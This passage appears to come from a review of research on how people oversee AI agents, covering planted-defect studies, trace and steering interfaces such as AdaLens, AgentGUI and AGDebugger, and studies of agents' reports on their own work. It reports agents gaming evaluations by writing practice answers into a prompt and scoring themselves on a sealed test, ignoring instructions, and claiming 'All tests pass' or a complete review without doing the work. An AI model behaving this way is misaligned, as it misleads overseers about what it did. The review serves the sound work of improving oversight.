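| Made general checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

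In 28 of these tasks, people made extra checks that could not have revealed the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. The paper's claim that participants never produced evidence of the defect is slightly overstated, because they did so in 35 of the 71 tasks. When they did, they usually recognised and fixed the defect.

Confidence ratings were almost no use for detecting missed defects. In the first round, they averaged 4.12 when people missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it. Thoroughness ratings were more informative. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, these ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the task where they fixed the defect. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

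Skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The fix rate varied even more by defect, with nine of 12 people fixing the refund defect but only one of 12 fixing a program that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. The overall rate of 39 per cent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

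After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks led them to recognise the defect more often. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of this improvement, since one participant said the first results suggested "there might be a trap".

Any extra vigilance after an obvious failure may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it isn't a reliable estimate, but it does justify another experiment.

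### Why visibility alone is not enough

Participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* study had the complete code and still missed most of the silent defects. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that making an agent's actions visible does not ensure effective oversight. A raw trace lists actions in order, so users have to work out how each one relates to their request.

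Their argument draws on 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, in which a language model identified 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 13.0 per cent of these, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5 per cent it departed from an agreed plan or the expected course of work. In another 10.3 per cent, it misreported its own actions. One user found that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Reddit users are more likely to post about striking failures, so these figures don't show how often each kind occurs.

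The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate written scenarios for 23 kinds of failure. Users tended to expect the kinds they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These are opinions about scenarios, so they don't show what people would notice in practice. Still, they are a reason not to treat seeing few failures in a trace as evidence that serious ones are absent.

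Mittal and colleagues recommend organising a running agent's actions by the user's goals. They also want the interface to provide evidence after a run, such as screenshots or short video replays, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's own report. In the pizza order, for example, a picture of the cart would contradict the log.

It would help much less with the fire drill, because a replay would show the agent finding a real calendar entry and sending a matching email, but not any source the agent never opened. In the third trace study, both interfaces included all the screenshots, and people still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each.

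### The check that could prove the work wrong

A check is useful only if it could fail. Suppose that correct work always passes it, and wrong work passes with probability $m$. If a share $\pi$ of an agent's jobs are correct, the chance that a job is correct after passing is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)m}$$

In an invented example where 80 per cent of jobs are correct and all correct work passes the check, a pass raises the chance that a job is correct to only 81 per cent if wrong work passes 95 per cent of the time, but to 99 per cent if wrong work passes 5 per cent of the time. The screen might show the same green tick in both cases.

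A trace view should therefore give each requirement and assumption a check that would fail if it were false, along with the result. The specification in the third trace study listed assumptions, but readers had to think of a test for themselves. These are the checks that three of the earlier examples needed:

| What the agent took for granted | Check that could prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| One fire drill covers all staff | Search for every drill that week, in all buildings |
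| The family lives outside Washington State | Ask where they live, or show the savings at both prices |
| The program handles refunds correctly | Enter a charge and an equal refund |

The view should also show the expected result before the actual one. In five of the coding tasks, people overlooked a defect that their own test had exposed, and a line such as "Expected 0, got 30" is hard to misread. If nobody has run a suitable check, the view should mark the item as untested.

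Someone still has to think of the right check. The user's request is a better starting point than the trace, because the trace follows the same steps as the agent. For example, the words "all staff" in the request raise the question of who might have a different drill. A second language model could suggest such questions, although it might make the same assumptions as the first. Users can also let the agent write the tests, as one participant in *Looks Fine to Me* did, but they then need to know what those tests leave out.

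None of these studies tested a display like this. A fair experiment would compare it with the specification from the third trace study, using new tasks with planted errors, and count both the wrong answers people catch and the right ones they reject. Some of the errors should be ones that none of the suggested checks can detect, because a row of passed checks could make people as overconfident as a row of ticks.

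## Watching and redirecting a running agent: AdaLens, AgentGUI and AGDebugger

By the time the fire-drill trace is complete, 200 people have the email, and a manager who finds the mistake can only send a correction. Stopping the agent after step 5 would have prevented this. To do that, the manager has to be watching the screen and needs a display that is readable while the agent works and controls that take effect before its next action.

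Many users don't watch an agent while it works. For *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who analysed data with ChatGPT, which wrote and ran the code for them. Seven hardly ever opened the code while the model was writing it, and did something else until the result arrived. Six inspected the code afterwards, especially when the findings were important, but most of the eight found this difficult.

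WaitGPT therefore draws a diagram that grows as the model writes. Its nodes are tables, operations such as filtering or merging, and results. The tool runs each operation as soon as its code is ready, and small grid icons show how the table's size changes. In the paper's example, a lecturer has the model merge a table of students with a table of their marks, and notices that the merged table has too few rows. She changes the merge to match on student IDs and reruns the code, without asking the model to rewrite it.

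The icon helps there because the mistake changes the number of rows. If the model had averaged the wrong column, the icon would look normal, and she would have to read the column name in the node. Xie and colleagues report that the 12 people in their user study found errors easier to spot and had more confidence in the results.

### How AdaLens shows a run

WaitGPT follows one script at a time, while AdaLens is for longer analyses, in which an agent pursues several questions in parallel and uses the answers to decide what to examine next. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) designed AdaLens over about six months with three researchers who already used agents for data analysis. One researcher's tools could not pause a task, so changing or stopping one part of an analysis meant interrupting all of it.

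A coordinating model writes plans, each for one line of inquiry, and sends them to worker models. The workers write and run code, then return a summary and a set of "atomic insights". An atomic insight is a single finding, such as a trend or an outlier, with links to the code, charts and output behind it. The coordinator reads the results and writes the next plans. Each round is called a step.

The user follows the run in three linked views:

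- The chat view lists the user's messages, the plans and the agent's reports.
- The storyline view, the largest, shows the whole run on a timeline from left to right.
- The inspector view shows the evidence for whatever the user has selected, along with a grid of how many findings involve each column of the data.

Storyline charts usually draw each character in a story as a line, and bring the lines together when the characters share a scene. In AdaLens, each line is a column of the data table, and each scene is a card for one plan. In an invented example, the manager gives the agent a table of past fire drills with columns for building, weekday and evacuation time. In the first step, one worker compares the buildings and another compares the weekdays. The "building" line runs into the first card and the "weekday" line into the second. The "evacuation time" line splits and runs into both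 cards, because both workers used that column, then rejoins to the right of them. In the next step, the agent checks whether the slowest building held all its drills on Fridays, so all three lines run into one new card.

A card first shows the plan and its status, then becomes a summary when the worker finishes. Small symbols inside the card represent the atomic insights, and each column's line continues to the insights that use that column. The size of a symbol varies with an importance score, which combines statistical measures with a language model's rating of how interesting the finding is. The label on a column's line is larger when more of that step's insights involve the column.

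The labels show what the agent is concentrating on, which is why an analyst who tried the tool found them important, but they don't show whether the analysis is correct. A label would be the same size if a worker had misread evacuation times in seconds as minutes. Similarly, two cards that share a line use the same column but may contradict each other.

The inspector's grid may be the most useful part for oversight, because it shows what the agent has not examined. If no finding involved the "building" column, the manager would see an empty row or column in the grid, whereas nothing in a trace would draw attention to the gap. However, the grid covers only the columns in the table, so it could not show that somebody had left the South building's drills out of the data.

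### A layout that grows to the right

A display of a finished story can arrange all its lines at once, but a running analysis keeps adding cards. If the layout rearranged everything each time, users would have to search again for cards they had already found. GROVE, the graph of merged outputs, has this problem when it recalculates its layout after a filter.

AdaLens adapts three operations from StoryFlow, an earlier storyline method. Ordering chooses the vertical order of the lines so that few cross, alignment keeps each line as straight as possible, and compaction removes unused space. StoryFlow applies these operations to a complete story, but AdaLens applies them only to the newest part of the run, so the older cards and lines keep their arrangement. AdaLens starts from the order the lines already have at that part's left edge.

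AdaLens doesn't go back to change the order, so one that suited the first step may cause many crossings in the tenth. Two lines may also run side by side only because they started that way, so their vertical closeness does not mean that the columns are related.

Liu and colleagues considered trees and flow diagrams, but these need a definite parent or dependency for each item, which an analysis doesn't always have. They also considered a timeline of tasks, which would show the order of the work but leave users to work out where the same column came up again. Their reasons are sensible, though they did not test the storyline against either alternative.

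### Two levels of steering

AdaLens has eight controls. Focus, Ignore and Elaborate change what the coordinator plans next, and the other five act on individual plans:

| Control | What the user does | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Selects a summary, insight or column for the agent to pursue | At the next step |
| Ignore | Selects a summary, insight or column for the agent to avoid | At the next step |
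| Elaborate | Asks for a deeper explanation of one summary or insight | At the next step |
| Create | Writes a new plan | In the current batch if the agent is sending out plans, otherwise at the next step |
| Launch | Starts a waiting plan or resumes a paused one | At once |
| Pause | Suspends a running plan and keeps its progress | Until the user resumes it |
| Modify | Pauses a plan and rewrites its description | When the user relaunches the plan |
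| Terminate | Ends a plan for good | At once if the plan is waiting or paused, otherwise after its current operation |

With the first three, the user clicks an item and AdaLens drafts a message to the coordinator. For summaries and insights, it can include the selected text as context, and the user can edit a Focus or Ignore message before sending it. This saves the user from describing which of thirty findings they mean. Plans already running continue, so a user who selects Ignore may still see results about the ignored topic for a while.

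A social media analyst used the controls on individual plans to investigate a measure in his dataset called "hot_degree", which nobody had explained to him. He asked which other columns it was related to, and the agent started two plans, one for numerical columns and one for categories and yes-or-no values. He paused both, terminated the second and relaunched the first, which linked the measure most strongly to counts of a user's posts, media items and followers. He then created a plan to predict the measure from these three counts, and the resulting model explained 95 per cent of its variation.

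The controls did what he wanted, but they left a gap in the answer. He had asked about all the other columns, and nobody examined the categories after he terminated the second plan. A yes-or-no column, such as whether an account is verified, could explain some of the remaining 5 per cent. The agent should note in its final report that the user stopped this part of the analysis, because a later reader might otherwise assume the agent checked it and found nothing.

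### From an ignored column to a new plan

A basketball analyst used the other group of controls on tracking data from the Christmas Day 2015 game between the Cleveland Cavaliers and the Golden State Warriors. He first asked the agent to explore the data thoroughly, without giving it a specific question.

Some of the first findings involved the ball's coordinates, which didn't interest him. He selected Ignore and clicked the lines for two columns, "ball_zone" and "ball_z". AdaLens marked both lines and sent the coordinator an instruction to give these columns lower priority. Neither column appeared in later steps.

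He then noticed a summary about blocked shots between Andrew Bogut of the Warriors and LeBron James of the Cavaliers. He selected Focus, clicked the summary, and chose "Bogut" and "James" from its suggested topics. In the next step, every plan the coordinator proposed was about these two players.

One of the new insights was that blocked shots between the two were much more common in the first period than in the third. He used Elaborate on it, and the agent returned a more detailed account of the pattern. At the end, he asked for a report on the whole exploration.

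The case shows that a few clicks can redirect an analysis, though they may not have improved this one. The name "ball_z" suggests the height of the ball, which would be useful for studying blocked shots. The analyst had dismissed this column before he knew blocked shots would become his topic. The coordinator may return to an ignored column if the main goal requires it, but "ball_z" did not reappear. An interface could remind users of earlier Ignore choices when they change direction.

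Elaborate has a different weakness, because it prompts for the causes of a finding without first checking whether the finding is sound. Two players can have only a few blocked shots between them in one game, so a difference between two periods could easily be chance. A language model can produce a plausible explanation even for a chance difference. A fourth control, perhaps called "Check", could have a worker test the finding on other games or recount it from the raw data before anyone explains it.

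The Focus request also narrowed the run more than the screen would show, because the inspector's grid counts findings by column, and an analysis of two players can use as many columns as an analysis of both teams.

### The study with 12 students

Liu and colleagues also recruited 12 students aged 20 to 26 who had experience with data analysis and language models. After 15 minutes of instruction and practice, each spent 15 minutes on set tasks with a dataset about students' school performance. They had to inspect the run, manage parallel plans, steer the analysis and review the final output. They then used the system freely for 10 minutes, filled in a questionnaire and took part in an interview.

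The average SUS score was 87.08 out of 100, which is very high. Nine of the 12 participants completed the tasks with only the written instructions, and the other three needed help with some operations. Four said the symbols and steering controls could take time to master.

Participants' behavior in the free period is better evidence than the ratings, because nobody told them which features to use. Eleven of the 12 went back to earlier insights and looked at the columns or evidence behind them. Nine used Focus or Elaborate to start a further analysis, and five of those nine edited the drafted message first. So people understood the controls well enough to use them for their own purposes.

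The AdaLens study had no comparison interface. All 12 participants thought AdaLens would suit long analyses better than a chat window, but they were comparing it with their memories of other tools. Its advantage could come from the storyline or from being able to pause and stop plans, which a chat window could also offer. Testing AdaLens against a chat window with the same eight controls would separate the two explanations.

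The study also didn't plant any mistakes. One participant said he could immediately tell whether the agent had gone off track, and several others said seeing the process increased their trust, confidence or sense of control. But people who checked finished traces were often confident even when they had missed errors, so these comments can't replace a count of mistakes caught. A suitable test would give one worker a faulty column or an irrelevant plan, then record how many people stopped it and how long they took.

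Fifteen minutes of tasks is also short for a system designed for long runs. The main complaint about length came from the social media analyst, who had trouble connecting related results that were far apart on the timeline and said "it becomes easy to get lost in the middle". The basketball analyst wanted clearer links between branches, and four of the students wanted less clutter. Their sessions lasted an hour or less, so these problems would probably be worse in an overnight run.

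### AgentGUI: the same run at four levels of detail

A person who runs several agents at once needs to look into each of them quickly. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, present an interface that draws the agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk gives the user tabs for the agent's activity, its task and its files. Four tabs show the run itself:

| Tab | What it shows |
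|---|---|
| Activity feed | The agent's reasoning, text, tool calls and results, each in its own visual style |
| Overview | A timeline of how long the agent spent on each activity |
| Agent console | The commands and code that the agent ran |
| Debug terminal | A log of the calls to the model, with token counts |

This is view switching, with each tab suited to a different question. A user can start with the overview to find out why a run took 40 minutes, or go straight to the console to find out why a program failed to install.

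Zhao and colleagues tested the display with eight people and four recorded runs of 19 to 40 minutes. An agent trained an image classifier in two of the runs and improved a prompt for medical exam questions in the other two. Each person answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and about another in the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for that agent. Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, and participants had five minutes to explore each one. The quiz included directions for finding the relevant information.

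People took an average of 90 seconds per question and got 93 per cent right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80 per cent with the dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.023 for time and 0.031 for accuracy). Without one score of 50 per cent, the dashboard's average accuracy would be about 84 per cent. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

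The statistical test suits such a small group. If the interface made no difference, each person's result could just as easily have been reversed, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of these patterns with an average difference at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one. For questions about how the agent had spent its time, the p-value was 2/256, or 0.008, the smallest possible, so all eight people must have answered these faster with AgentGUI.

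Like North and Shneiderman's experiment with census data, the study shows that a better display speeds up lookup when people know what they are looking for. But the recordings also contained behaviour that an overseer ought to notice without being asked. In one, the agent wrote the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions. It scored 100 per cent on those questions and 42 per cent on the real test. In another, the agent scored itself twice on a test that was supposed to stay sealed. The paper does not report how many participants noticed either problem. The quiz could easily have also asked them whether they would accept each run, which would have been closer to real oversight.

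### An automated manager did the steering

AgentGUI's users can redirect an agent by sending a message, which interrupts what it is doing, or by changing the task description, which takes effect after the current turn. They can also hand the task to a different model. Zhao and colleagues did not test any of this with people, and they list live human steering as future work.

The paper's other headline result, a gain of up to 34 percentage points in task completion, came from an automated manager. This is a second language model that divides the task into criteria, searches the trace and files for evidence, and sends the agent feedback on what is missing. In the experiment, small Qwen models had to produce 15 files from an invented patient record. If a run was incomplete, a larger Qwen model audited it once and the agent continued.

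| Size of the agent's model (billions of parameters) | Runs completed before the audit | Runs completed after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 98% |

Much of the largest gain probably came from fixing one technical fault. The model with 4 billion parameters tended to save its files under full paths, which the system rejected, and the audit flagged the files as missing. Catching this is useful, but it takes much less judgement than noticing a wrong assumption. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so a file full of wrong figures would have counted as complete.

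The design also favoured the manager. Runs that were already complete did not get an audit, so the audits could not make them worse. The experiment also did not include runs that got a second attempt without an audit, which could have fixed some of the failures. The results support using an automatic check for missing files, and the audits accounted for less than 1 per cent of the tokens. They don't show whether people steer better with AgentGUI.

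### AGDebugger: rewinding to an earlier message

AdaLens and AgentGUI let users change what an agent does next, and AGDebugger also lets them go back to an earlier point in the run. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) introduces AGDebugger for developers whose agents work in teams. A typical team has one agent that plans, others that browse the web, read files and write code, and another that runs the code. The agents work by sending each other messages, and can send 70 to 90 to answer a single question.

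The user can pause the team, step through its messages one at a time, or send a new one. Rewinding works like this:

1. Before each message, AGDebugger saves the state of every agent, such as the address of the web page that the browsing agent has open.
2. The user picks an earlier message and, if they like, changes its text.
3. AGDebugger restores the agents to the saved state and starts a new branch of the conversation from there.
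4. The agents continue from the changed message. The old branch stays on the screen, and a small chart shows the branches next to each other.

This lets developers test an explanation for a failure. In the paper's main example, the agents had to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 and report how many at-bats he had. The planning agent told the browsing agent to identify the player on a statistics page. A participant rewrote the instruction to tell the browsing agent to sort the table by walks and report the figure in the first row. If the new branch succeeds, the old instruction was probably too vague. If it fails again, the browsing agent may be misreading the table.

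In the fire drill example, the manager could return to the calendar search and change "first result only" to "all results". But returning the agent to an earlier step does not undo what it has already done outside the system. The 200 people would still have the first email, and the new branch would send them a second one. Epperson and colleagues give email as an example of an action that is nearly impossible to undo, and suggest that developers monitor such actions, check them in advance or restrict them.

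The problem is less obvious with web pages. AGDebugger saves a page's address and the position on it, but not what the website has stored. If an agent has added a pizza to an online cart, rewinding to the previous message may leave the pizza there, and the next attempt may add another.

### Two of eight reached the right answer

In the first part of the user study, six people with experience of language models looked for the errors in two failed runs. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version without rewinding or the chart for the other, with 15 minutes for each. With AGDebugger, they read for about 10 minutes before they changed anything. Five of the six preferred the full version, mainly for its rewinding, but the group described the errors equally well with both. The study found no sign that rewinding helped people work out what had gone wrong, though it was too small to rule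 out a benefit.

In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors the first group had found and had 30 minutes to correct one failed run. Two of them got the agents to produce the right answer. All eight edited at least one message, and they rated rewinding 4.9 out of 5.

The participants made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Some edits failed because participants did not know what an agent could do. For example, the browsing agent can perform only one action per instruction, so telling it to visit three websites did not work. Others failed because the agents largely ignored them. One participant resorted to writing "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE".

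Both successful participants had edited a message near the beginning. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort the table first. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit has less influence because the model still reads all the earlier messages. This explanation is reasonable, but two successes are very little evidence for it.

One successful rerun doesn't prove that an edit worked. Suppose a run has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding when restarted without any edit. Someone who makes five useless edits and reruns the agent after each one then has a 67 per cent chance of seeing at least one success ($1 - 0.8^5$). Luck is less of a concern in this study, since the agents had consistently failed both tasks. In everyday work it could easily mislead users, and AGDebugger has no tool for comparing repeated runs.

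The success rate was low even though these participants had more help than most overseers would. They knew that the run had failed and where others had found errors, and for test questions like these, AGDebugger's chart marks each branch as right or wrong. People can rate the rewind button highly even when most of them fail to fix the run.

### How long people have to intervene

AGDebugger's participants worked on finished runs, but a person watching a live agent may have about a minute. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied the short waits after someone gives an agent a task. Of the 12 daily users they interviewed, 10 often watched the agent in case it made a wrong assumption. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the traces hard to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to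 another work task while they waited, and seven mentioned their phone or social media.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. A second model reads the agent's work and lists decisions that the user's request left open, such as the formula for the number of dishes at a shared meal. It also suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask this model questions, but the model can't change the agent's work, so the user has to move a message into the main chat to steer the agent. In the fire-drill example, Sidecar might point out that the agent was reading only the first calendar result.

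Sixteen people made either short videos or small web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 seconds without it.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits during which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling of fragmented attention (median, 1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
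| Involvement in what the agent was doing (median, 1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants said that Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one he wanted, and intervened. Without Sidecar, he had understood what the agent was doing only when he saw the result. These reports are encouraging, but the study did not count the unwanted decisions people missed. Some participants looked at Sidecar instead of the agent's code, so they depended on the second model to pick out the right decisions. Sidecar's suggestions came too fast for some, and the higher mental demand may discourage people from using it all day.

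A simple model shows why timing matters. Let $w$ be the seconds between the moment a mistake becomes visible and the action that makes it permanent, $r$ the seconds a person needs to recognise it and stop the agent, and $g$ the seconds between looks at the screen. If the person looks at regular intervals unrelated to the mistake, the chance of stopping the agent in time is

$$P=\frac{w-r}{g}\qquad\text{for } r<w<r+g$$

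With the invented values $w = 30$, $r = 15$ and $g = 60$, the chance is 25 per cent. A clearer display that halves the time to recognise the mistake raises the chance to 37.5 per cent, while looking twice as often instead raises it to 50 per cent. If recognition takes longer than 30 seconds, looking more often doesn't help.

The studies suggest that recognition is often too slow. AgentGUI's users took an average of 90 seconds to answer one question about a recorded run, longer than the typical wait in the Sidecar study. Someone who had followed the run from the start would probably be faster, but someone returning from their email would not have followed it.

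A pause removes the time limit, provided the agent stops by itself before the action that matters. In the interviews for WaitGPT, one person had told ChatGPT to ask permission before it wrote and ran any code. Being asked at every step would soon become tiresome, and people might start to approve everything. It makes more sense for an agent to stop only before actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. Stops matter less in AdaLens because its agents analyse data and draw charts, so a late correction mostly wastes time and tokens.

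People can also steer an agent before the run starts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plans with the user and then shares the work. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compares two systems that apply a similar idea to data analysis. One went through the task step by step, with assumptions and code the user could edit. The other showed the assumptions, plan and code for the whole task as three editable phases. In a study with 18 people, users reported significantly more control with these systems than with an ordinary chat.

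A shared plan helps only with mistakes that are visible in it. The fire-drill agent's plan would have looked fine: find the drill in the calendar, get the staff list and send the email. The agent made its mistake when it read only the first search result. Pausing before step 6 would have let the manager see a message naming the North building's car park next to a list of all 200 staff, and take as long as needed to notice that 60 of them work in the South building.

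## Reports that agents write about their own work

A manager who left the fire-drill agent to work alone would probably have read only its final message: "I have emailed all 200 members of staff about the fire drill." The message is true, but it leaves out that the agent took only the first calendar result, a detail that might have made the manager suspicious.

An agent that reports on its own work chooses both what to do and what to mention, so the same mistake can affect both. The fire-drill agent assumed that there was only one drill, so it had nothing else to report. A tutorial or a storyline can also leave out something important, but not for this reason. Whoever writes a tutorial doesn't write the output that the learner later has to check, and AdaLens draws a card for every plan, whether or not the agent would have mentioned it.

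### Plans, reports and logs in 5,851 sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, use the term "narrative layer" for the text an agent writes about its own work. It consists of the plan, in which the agent states what it will do, and the self-report, which is its final message. The log of tool calls is not part of this layer, because the software around the model records it.

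They compared all three in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions by developers working on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 82.9 per cent of the sessions. The comparison worked like this:

1. A language model extracted the planned steps from the agent's earlier messages and the claims from its final one. Some planned steps came directly from to-do lists that the agents kept.
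2. Scripts sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands.
3. Simple rules matched each claim to a logged action that involved the same file or command. A language model judged the claims that the rules could not place.

| Measure | Result | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Planned steps that the agent never carried out | 27.7% | 2,646 sessions |
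| Logged actions that no claim in the report refers to | 90.6% | 5,115 sessions |
| Claims without support in the log | 35.3% | 20,641 claims |

The first figure is approximate. The comparison used only the type of action, so a plan to edit one file counted as carried out if the agent edited a different one. But in a check of 171 extracted steps, 33 did not appear in the agent's text, so some "abandoned" steps were never planned. Departures from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35).

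The high omission rate mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so "I updated the 12 test files" would count as covering one. A report with four claims therefore leaves out at least 93 per cent of 59 actions, even if every claim is accurate and well chosen.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model reconstruct the list of action types from the report alone. The reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, and they conclude that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log. But this score also depends on length. If the log had 59 actions, a list of four actions, all correct, would score only $2\times4/(4+59)=0.13$.

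### Do reports drift back towards the plan?

The paper's most interesting claim is that when an agent departs from its plan, its report resembles the plan more than what it did. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ as sequences of action types. $\text{LCS}$ is the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They then compute

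$$\text{Div}=1-\frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|},\qquad \text{Rep}=\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)-\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Divergence, $\text{Div}$, is zero if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order. The repair index, $\text{Rep}$, is positive if the report is closer to the plan than to the log. The median repair index was zero, but the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55).

Part of this correlation comes from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, it also contains everything the report shares with the plan, so the repair index can't be above zero. More generally, the index can't exceed $\text{Div}\times|P|/|R|$, a limit that rises with divergence whatever the agent writes. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences, as the paper does, doesn't remove this limit. Pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how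 much of the correlation the formula produces by itself.

### "All tests pass"

In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass" in its final message, but it had never run the tests. The log beside the message lists twelve actions, each of which either read files or searched the test files with grep, a text-search program.

The tests might have passed if run, but the log has no record of anyone running them. A developer who believed the claim would have had less reason to run them. Reading the changed code would not have exposed the problem, because the code would be the same whether or not anyone had run the tests.

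Claims about outcomes, such as "All tests pass", made up 32 per cent of all claims. They are harder to check than claims about actions. A reader can check "I edited the settings file" by following a link to the edit, but checking that all tests pass requires a link to a test run and its result.

The 35.3 per cent rate of unsupported claims is unreliable, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge. They compared the model's verdicts on 99 claims with human judgements. The model accepted 66 of the claims, compared with 36 in the human coding, and agreement was little better than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They call the rate a lower bound because the model mostly erred in the agent's favour. However, in an earlier round with a "partial" option, 77 per cent of the human judgements were "partial", so the true rate depends heavily on how one counts partly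 supported claims.

### Better evidence on false claims and omissions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). This result is stronger because one researcher compared each report with the records and another verified the judgements.

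They also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them, a sample that excludes errors users didn't notice. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so it had not updated the pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) as the developer wanted. Users took an average of 4.3 further turns to deal with such problems.

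Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents built on 12 models sets of files to review. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Reports on those incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

| Report on an incomplete review | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
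|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Agents that opened every file missed 32.4 per cent of the defects. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, but their users knew it was incomplete. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

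Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful over reports that admit gaps. They did not test this, but such training would encourage agents to leave out the gaps an overseer needs to know about.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured omissions in a more useful way than counting actions. They generated 4,799 questions about agents' work on 37 programming tasks, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A language model then answered them from different records:

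| Record | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including internal reasoning | 92.7% |

On a sample of questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision, answers based on the reports were correct 55 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for answers based on the full record. The study had no human readers, and its questions came from the full record, which gives that record an advantage. In one case, an agent fixing Django, a web framework, found that a password change could cause a server error for some users on a second device. Its reports did not convey this, though it would matter to anyone deciding whether to accept the fix.

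### Three ways to tie a report to the record

An interface can link each claim to the logged action behind it, have a separate model write the summary, or build a display directly from the log. In the two cases above, they would work differently:

| Safeguard | "All tests pass", with no test run | The fire drill in the wrong building |
|---|---|---|
| Links from claims to actions | The claim has no test run to link to | The claim links to 200 real emails |
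| Summary by a separate model | Can point out that no tests ran | Can mention the limited search, but may make the same assumption |
| Display built from the log | Can show "Test runs: 0" | Can show "First result only", if the reader knows why it matters |

The best evidence from human readers comes from tests of *HANSEL*, a tool that links a web agent's answer to the pages it is based on. Among correct answers, people took an average of 130 seconds with the links and 168 without. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, although accuracy did not improve significantly. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions. The tool also missed about one in seven pages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

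*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) links an agent's claims to actions, files and tests in a graph. In one example, an agent finished a new function, passed its tests, then fixed a missed case and tested again. The agent reported one passing run in its final message, while the graph showed which test covered which part of the work. Software copies the log entries unchanged, but a language model draws the links, so a link can be wrong. The paper has no user study.

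A link can also lead to evidence that is real but supports a different claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers by AI research agents, distinguishes invented numbers from real ones reported for the wrong experiment. Only the misattributed numbers have a record to link to. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent reported that its fix was live and "healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version. A link to the health check therefore needs to show which version it tested.

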